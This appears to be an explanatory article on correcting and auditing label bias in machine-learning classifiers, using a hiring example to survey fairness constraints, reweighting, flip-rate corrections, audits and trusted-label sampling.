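In the first row, the model accepts qualified people at the same rate whether their labels are right or wrong, so the two shares are equal and the test is correct. In the other rows, the evaluators marked down many of the qualified people whom the model rejects, so the test doesn't count those people as qualified. In the college example, the true positive rate for group a is 1, so an auditor would report a gap of 0.15 when the true gap is 0.32.

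When evaluators mark down files at random, a model can copy those markdowns only on the files it was trained on, because nothing in a new file predicts them. Testing on new files therefore shows whether the model has memorized the random markdowns. It doesn't reveal bias against a college the evaluators distrust, because they also mark down new files that list that college.

The false positive rate is harder to measure because even random markdowns distort it. In an earlier example, they raised group b's recorded rate from 0.20 to 0.30.

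If the evaluators also pass some unqualified people at random, the recorded true positive rate is wrong as well. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, write it as

recorded true positive rate = c × true positive rate + (1 − c) × false positive rate,

where c is the share of recorded positives who are qualified. Suppose the evaluators mark down 10 qualified people in group b and pass 10 unqualified ones, so c is 0.8. A model with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups would then have a recorded true positive rate of 0.68 in group b and 0.80 in group a. The auditor would see a disparity that doesn't exist.

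### Training under equal opportunity

Fairness constraints often make a model less accurate. But Blum and Stangl's *Recovering from Biased Data* proves that training under an equal opportunity constraint can produce the most accurate rule for the true labels, even when the constraint is checked only on biased labels.

In their model, group a's data is correct. The best rule that the features allow accepts the same share of each group and is wrong about each person with the same probability, η, which is below one half. The two groups therefore have equal base rates. Group b's data can be wrong in two ways. First, some people may be missing, because each qualified person stays in the data with probability k1 and each unqualified person with probability k0. Second, evaluators label each remaining qualified person as unqualified with probability r1. The firm has unlimited data and picks the rule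 with the fewest recorded errors among those with equal recorded true positive rates for the two groups.

If w is group b's share of the population, the firm ends up with the best rule when both of these hold:

(1 − w)(1 − 2η) + w[(1 − η) k1 (1 − 2r1) − η k0] > 0,

(1 − w)(1 − 2η) + w[(1 − η) k0 − η k1 (1 − 2r1)] > 0.

The first inequality compares the best rule with rejecting everyone, so it concerns only the people whom the best rule accepts. In group a, a share 1 − η of them have positive labels and a share η have negative labels, so positives outnumber negatives by 1 − 2η. The square brackets give the same difference for group b, where it may be negative. If the weighted sum of the two differences is positive, the best rule makes fewer recorded errors than rejecting everyone. The second inequality similarly compares the best rule with accepting everyone. Blum and Stangl show that no other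 comparisons are needed, because every other rule that satisfies the constraint makes at least as many recorded errors as one of these three.

For example, suppose group b is a quarter of the applicants, η is 0.3, no applicants are missing from the data, and evaluators give negative labels to 40% of group b's qualified members. Among the people in group b whom the best rule accepts, 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% have a positive recorded label. Because this is less than half, a model trained without the constraint would reject the whole group. Under equal opportunity, it could do this only by rejecting all of group a too, which would cause many errors. The left sides of the inequalities are 0.26 and 0.46, both positive, so the firm gets the best rule. If group b were three quarters of the applicants, the first would be −0.02, and the firm would reject everyone in both groups.

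The method can work despite very severe bias if group b is small. If group b is at most a quarter of the population, the inequalities hold for any η below 1/3, no matter how many people are missing from the data or what share of qualified people evaluators mark down, as long as they don't mark down all of them. If group b is at most a third of the population, the inequalities hold for any η below 1/4.

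Equal opportunity works here because the recorded true positive rate stays correct when people are randomly missing from the data or randomly mislabeled as negative. The best rule therefore satisfies the constraint on the biased data. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, which the mislabeling distorts, so the best rule appears to violate the constraint and training excludes it. If people are missing but none are mislabeled, equalized odds works under the same conditions as equal opportunity.

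Demographic parity fails when people are missing from the data. Suppose half of each group is qualified, the features determine who is qualified, and half of group b's qualified people are missing. The best rule then accepts half of group a's files but only a third of group b's. If the only bias is that evaluators mark people down, nobody is missing and the best rule accepts equal shares of both groups. Blum and Stangl consider demographic parity inadequate in this case too, which seems too pessimistic. Sharma and Deshpande derive a separate condition for demographic parity, which reduces to the two inequalities above when nobody is missing.

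### How far the result extends

Sharma and Deshpande prove that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. They also relax the assumption that the best rule is equally likely to be wrong about everyone. If this probability varies from person to person but never exceeds a limit below one half, the inequalities are still sufficient with that limit in place of η.

Even this version excludes applicants who are close to 50% likely to be qualified, and many real applicants are. For such cases, Sharma and Deshpande consider a model that can decline to decide, with a penalty of δ for declining and 1 for an error. If δ is 0.3, the best such model decides only when the probability is at most 0.3 or at least 0.7. If its true positive rates are equal across groups among the cases it decides, and the inequalities hold with δ in place of η, then a model trained under equal opportunity on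 the biased data makes the same decisions in all those cases. The theorem guarantees nothing about people between the two thresholds, including those most affected by random markdowns. In the earlier example with a flip rate of 0.2, the people who lost out had a true probability between 0.5 and 0.625.

Another of their theorems applies to any distribution of applicants and any set of candidate rules, but only when the bias is mild. The best rule must satisfy equal opportunity and remain the best after small distortions of the labels.

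Sharma and Deshpande also derive a limit on how many rounds of repeated bias the method can withstand. If group b is a quarter of the population, η is 0.1 and each round removes 10% of group b's remaining negatives, the limit is 14 rounds. This seems too strict at least when nothing else is wrong with the data, because repeated losses then have the same effect as one large loss, and both inequalities hold however large that loss is.

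All of these results require that the best rule satisfy the constraint on the true labels. The second firm, whose evaluators make no mistakes and whose group b has fewer qualified people, could lose accuracy by training under equal opportunity. The results also require the markdowns to be random. If the evaluators marked down all 10 qualified people from one college, a model that rejects those 10 would already satisfy equal opportunity on the recorded labels, so the constraint would not change it. Sharma and Deshpande call such models of bias too simplistic to represent real historical bias accurately.

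### Reweighting the labels

A firm can also give some files more weight in training. Blum and Stangl increase the weight of group b's recorded positives until their weighted share of the group matches the share of positives in group a, which is half in this example. Group b has 40 recorded positives and 60 negatives, so each positive gets a weight of 1.5.

An applicant from group b who is 60% likely to be qualified had a score of 0.48 before the correction. The new score is

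1.5 × 0.48 / (1.5 × 0.48 + 0.52) = 0.58,

so the applicant now passes a threshold of 0.5. The correction moves the true probability that group b needs from 0.625 back to exactly 0.5, but only because the true base rate is also 0.5. If it were 0.2 in both groups, the same method would leave the cut-off at 0.54.

Reweighting can fail completely when the data also leaves out some people. Suppose 100 of the 400 people in group b are qualified, but evaluators wrongly label 50 of them unqualified, and 200 of the 300 unqualified people are missing from the data. The data then has 50 positives among 200 people in group b, a rate of 25%. If the true base rate in group a is also 25%, reweighting changes no weights, even though half of the qualified people in group b have the wrong label. An equal opportunity constraint can still recover the best rule here if group b is small enough.

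*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) derives weights by assuming instead that the true labels satisfy some fairness definition, and that the people who made the recorded labels stayed as close to the true ones as their bias allowed. The paper measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For demographic parity, these assumptions imply that bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by a constant for each group.

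Halving the odds is different from marking people down at random. The table compares evaluators who halve the odds with evaluators who mark down a random 20% of qualified people.

| True probability | Odds halved | 20% marked down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

Evaluators who halve one group's odds of a positive label give its members the benefit of the doubt less often, but they still recognise an outstanding applicant from either group. Halving the odds may therefore describe conscientious but biased people better than marking applicants down at random does.

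If the odds of a positive label are off by a constant factor, weighting the examples can undo the bias without changing any label. The factor is unknown, so Jiang and Nachum find it by trial and error. They train a model with equal weights and measure how far each group's rate of positive predictions is from the overall rate. If a group's rate is too low, they raise the weight of its positive labels, lower the weight of its negative ones, and train again, repeating this a fixed number of times. They prove that training on the biased labels with the right weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, except that some kinds of people count for more than before.

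On five standard datasets and four fairness definitions, their method had the smallest fairness violation in 15 of 20 comparisons with an unconstrained model and two other corrections. On the Adult census data, it reduced the violation of demographic parity from 0.117 to 0.004, while the error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. The error rate measures disagreement with the recorded labels, so the comparison doesn't show whether the method recovered the true ones.

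A second experiment does test this. Jiang and Nachum changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images in a set of handwritten digits to "2". The table gives the accuracy on correctly labeled test images.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 97.9% |
| Biased labels, no correction | 88.2% |
| Adjusting the trained model's outputs | 89.8% |
| Adding a penalty during training | 94.1% |
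| Reweighting | 96.2% |

Reweighting worked well even though the wrong labels were random and so did not follow the pattern that the method assumes. But the researchers had specified that 10% of the digits should be twos. A hiring firm would have to guess the corresponding figure, and if the second firm assumed equal base rates, it would correct for a bias that its evaluators don't have.

### Correcting for known flip rates

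If a firm knows how often its evaluators err, it can correct the loss, which is the penalty for wrong predictions that training tries to minimise. Let r1 again be the share of qualified people whom the evaluators mark down and r0 the share of unqualified people whom they pass. Write ℓ(1) for the penalty if the person is qualified and ℓ(0) for the penalty if not. The corrected penalties are

for a recorded positive: [(1 − r0) ℓ(1) − r1 ℓ(0)] / (1 − r0 − r1),

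for a recorded negative: [(1 − r1) ℓ(0) − r0 ℓ(1)] / (1 − r0 − r1).

These corrected penalties equal the penalties for the true labels when averaged over the random flips. In the hiring firm's group b, r1 is 0.2 and r0 is 0, so each recorded positive counts as 1.25 positives and −0.25 negatives. The 40 recorded positives count as 50 positives and −10 negatives. Adding the 60 recorded negatives gives 50 positives and 50 negatives, the true counts.

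*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) studies corrections in which each group has its own flip rates. It also adapts peer loss, a method that requires less knowledge of those rates. Peer loss takes the usual penalty for each person and subtracts the penalty from comparing one random group member's prediction with another's label. The difference measures how much better the model agrees with the labels than it would by chance.

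Random flips multiply this advantage over chance by 1 − r0 − r1. For example, the model that accepts 40 of the 50 qualified and 10 of the 50 unqualified people in group b agrees with 80% of the true labels and 74% of the recorded ones. Chance agreement is 50% in both cases, so the advantage falls from 0.30 to 0.24, which is 0.8 times its true value. The firm can recover the true advantage by dividing the measured one by 0.8, which requires knowing only the sum of the two flip rates. The paper proves that the corrected loss matches the ordinary loss on the true labels if this sum is below 1 in every group and half of each group is truly positive.

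Someone still has to supply the rates or their sum. Suppose a firm corrects group b's scores for markdowns at an assumed rate. With a threshold of 0.5, the true probability that members of group b need is

0.5 × (1 − assumed rate) / (1 − actual rate).

| Assumed rate | Needed if the actual rate is 0.2 | Needed if the actual rate is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
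| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.375 | 0.30 |

A small mistake in the rate reduces accuracy only slightly, because it changes decisions only for people who are about as likely to be qualified as not. If someone's true probability of being qualified is 0.52, rejecting them is wrong 52% of the time and accepting them is wrong 48% of the time. The mistake can affect the gap much more than it affects accuracy if many people are near the threshold.

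Adriaensen and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with a flip rate of 0.3. The method first predicts the true label, then applies the assumed flip rates to that prediction and compares the result with the recorded label. Accuracy on the true labels was highest when the assumed rate was 0.3 and changed little when the assumed rate was slightly off.

### Removing a fixed penalty

Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu (2023), in *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*, correct a different kind of bias, in which the recorded label is

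recorded label = f(features) + h(group) + random noise.

For example, admissions officers might add a point to every man's score and subtract one from every woman's. The correction doesn't require knowing how many points they added or subtracted.

The method of Grabowicz and colleagues gives the model the protected characteristic during training, so that the model can attribute the extra points to gender instead of to features that reveal gender. For each new applicant, the firm makes one prediction as if the applicant were a man and one as if the applicant were a woman, then takes a weighted average of the two. It uses the same weights for everyone, chosen to fit the training labels as well as possible. Grabowicz and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a suitable model, the result is f(features) plus a constant.

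For example, suppose a loan officer sets interest rates by salary but also charges non-white applicants more. If the lender deletes race from the training data, the model uses zip code as a substitute and predicts higher rates for everyone in some neighbourhoods. If the lender keeps race in the training data and then averages the model's predictions over race, the final rate depends only on salary.

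The hiring firm's markdowns don't fit the assumption, because they multiply the probability by 0.8 instead of subtracting a fixed amount. Even so, if the features have the same meaning in both groups, an equal-weighted average gives everyone a score of 0.9q, where q is the true probability. These scores rank all applicants correctly, although a threshold of 0.5 is slightly too strict for both groups.

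The method works less well when features have different meanings in the two groups, as the performance measure did in the four-person example, because averaging then applies a mixture of the two relationships to everyone. If discrimination has also affected a feature, such as an applicant's past salary, the firm must correct that feature first. Grabowicz and colleagues describe a multi-step version of the method that does this, which requires deciding which effects of group membership are unfair.

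### Collecting more labels

Collecting more labels can make a model worse if their bias isn't corrected. Li and colleagues showed this for methods that choose which case to label next, often the one the model is least sure about. Some of these methods are designed for fairness and collect more data from whichever group the model predicts less accurately.

In their first experiment, the researchers used high income in the Adult census data as the recorded label. To create a true label, they relabeled random low-income women as positive until women had the same positive rate as men. This setup might represent a project that wants to predict people's skills but records their pay. The project started with 10 recorded labels and bought up to 200 more, one at a time.

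The model was less accurate for women than for men when judged by the true labels, and the difference grew as the project collected more data. Judged by the recorded labels, it was more accurate for women, and the difference shrank. A project that used the recorded labels to decide which group needed more data would therefore have chosen men. True positive rates calculated from the recorded labels were also misleading. With one of the fairness methods, the gap in these rates had nearly closed after about 80 new labels, which would have seemed a good time to stop, but the gap calculated from the true labels was still widening.

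More data helped the model learn the recorded labels, including their bias. The experiment probably exaggerates this effect, because the researchers picked the extra women counted as positive at random from those with low incomes. No model could have told them apart from the other low-income women, so a model that predicted income well was bound to miss most of them.

The second experiment used real labels for 1,471 tweets, each rated for offensive language by about 10 people. To represent a worst case, Li and colleagues kept only the rating from the person with the largest bias against African American English for each tweet. For the true labels, they used an earlier set made by raters who were told to consider context. As the project collected more ratings, the recorded difference in accuracy between dialects approached zero while the true difference grew. They also found that recorded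 differences could mislead a developer choosing between models.

### Looking for label errors without clean labels

A model trained on biased labels can sometimes help find them. In confident learning, an auditor trains a model on part of the data and uses it to predict the labels of the rest, repeating this with different parts until every case has a prediction. The auditor then looks for recorded labels that differ from the model's confident predictions. A prediction counts as confident if its probability is at least the average probability the model assigns to that label among cases recorded with it.

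*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) adapts this to models that outline objects in images, such as tumours in medical scans. The labels are outlines that people drew, and they can be systematically too large or too small for one group. For each group, the researchers compute the share of suspected errors relative to the size of the object, and whether the outlines tend to be too large or too small.

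Parikh and colleagues tested the audit on 30,000 photographs of faces by shrinking the outlines for some of the women. They scored a model by dividing the area where the predicted and reference outlines overlap by the total area the two cover. When they raised the share of women with shrunken outlines from 50% to 75%, the gap in scores between men and women fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points when measured against the altered outlines, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured against the original ones. They call this the "biased ruler effect".

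The audit did better. The rate of suspected errors stayed around 3% for men. For women, it rose from 3.1% with no altered outlines to 9.3% when a quarter were altered and 15.0% when half were. The audit also correctly indicated that the women's outlines were too small. But when the researchers altered every woman's outline, the signal weakened because the model had learned to draw small outlines for women.

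The same limitation applies to the hiring firm's files. If the evaluators marked down everyone qualified from one college, the model's predictions would match their labels and the audit would find nothing. Random markdowns are easier to find, but finding them depends on the confidence threshold. When the features determine who is qualified, the 10 marked-down people have a score of 0.8. Recorded positives have an average score of 0.91 across both groups, so a shared threshold would miss all 10, while a separate threshold for group b would be 0.8 and catch them all.

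A high rate of suspected label errors can also have causes other than bad labels. In images of skin lesions, Parikh and colleagues found suspected error rates of 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin before they altered anything. Lesions on darker skin may have worse labels, or they may be harder to outline.

They also propose a correction that first learns each group's style of outlining and then draws every outline in the style of the group with better labels. With half of the women's outlines altered, the correction reduced the true gap from 5.5 to 0.5 points, while penalising unequal error rates during training left it at 5.7 because the penalty used the altered outlines. With all of the women's outlines altered, the correction reduced the gap from 21.0 to 8.9 points. The correction requires knowing which group has the better labels. When the researchers instead let the method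 select the group whose outlines were easiest to learn, the gap was 4.2 points with half of the women's outlines altered and 16.1 with all of them altered.

### Which labels decided one person's case

A rejected applicant may want to know whether biased labels affected their result. In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) look for a few training labels that, if different, would have changed the prediction for one person.

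Trying every combination of label changes is impossible, so the method ranks the training cases in two ways. The first ranking uses linear regression, where each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights show which labels matter most for a given person. The second ranks cases higher if they activate the same parts of the neural network as that person does. The method averages the two rankings, changes the top label, retrains the network and checks the prediction. If the prediction hasn't changed, the method tries changing the top two labels, and so on up to a limit. An auditor can restrict the search to suspicious labels, such as negative labels for people from the same group.

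Testing every possible change to a single label on three small datasets found 65 people whose prediction could change. The method identified 61 of them. On four larger datasets, it changed at most 0.1% of the labels and succeeded in altering the prediction for 9% to 22% of the people tested. Picking labels at random or by simple similarity succeeded for 2.5% to 7.5%.

In the hiring example, suppose the model gives an applicant from group b a score of 0.48 because 12 of 25 past applicants with the same file have a positive label. Changing one negative label to positive raises the score to 0.52 and turns the rejection into an acceptance. The applicant could then ask the firm to check the 13 negative labels, but all 13 could be correct, since the search only shows that changing one label would change the decision.

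Finding no solution doesn't clear the firm either, because changing 0.1% of labels may have no effect on someone harmed by a much larger pattern of bias, such as a qualified graduate of the distrusted college. Kim and colleagues say that choosing the limit and the suspicious labels requires subject expertise.

### A small set of trusted labels

Even a few reliable labels can be enough to settle questions that can't be settled with biased ones. Suppose the hiring firm could find out, perhaps with a work trial, which of 100 random applicants from group b were truly qualified. About 50 would be, and the firm could compare their true labels with the ones the evaluators gave them. If the evaluators had labelled 10 of these qualified applicants as unqualified, the estimated flip rate would be 0.20, with a margin of error of about 0.11. Correcting for a rate in this range would put the cut-off for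 group b between 0.43 and 0.57, compared with 0.625 without a correction.

The same 50 people would also expose a model that copies the evaluators, because it would accept only about 40 of them. They would distinguish this firm from the second one, whose evaluators made no mistakes. Ten marked-down people are too few to reveal a subtle pattern, but the firm would notice if they all came from the same college, and would then know not to use a correction that assumes labels were flipped at random.

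The sample has to include people with negative labels, because checking only the people whom the evaluators passed would never reveal who was wrongly marked down. The new labels also have to come from a process without the same bias, so asking the same evaluators to look again might achieve nothing.

Adriaensen and colleagues had a true label and a biased label for each of 856 students. The true label was whether the student passed an exam. The biased label came from people who guessed the result from the student's file after researchers had primed them against male students. The researchers compared the two labels to estimate flip rates and then trained a model on the biased labels. This model predicted the real exam results better than models with standard fairness corrections did, but the other models appeared better when the researchers judged them by the biased labels.

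A version that assumed the guessers never predicted a pass for a student who had failed did better than the version that estimated all four flip rates. Only 67 girls and 82 boys had failed, so the flip rates estimated for those students may have been inaccurate. With so few trusted labels, a simple assumption that is roughly right can be more useful than a more realistic one that requires estimating more rates.
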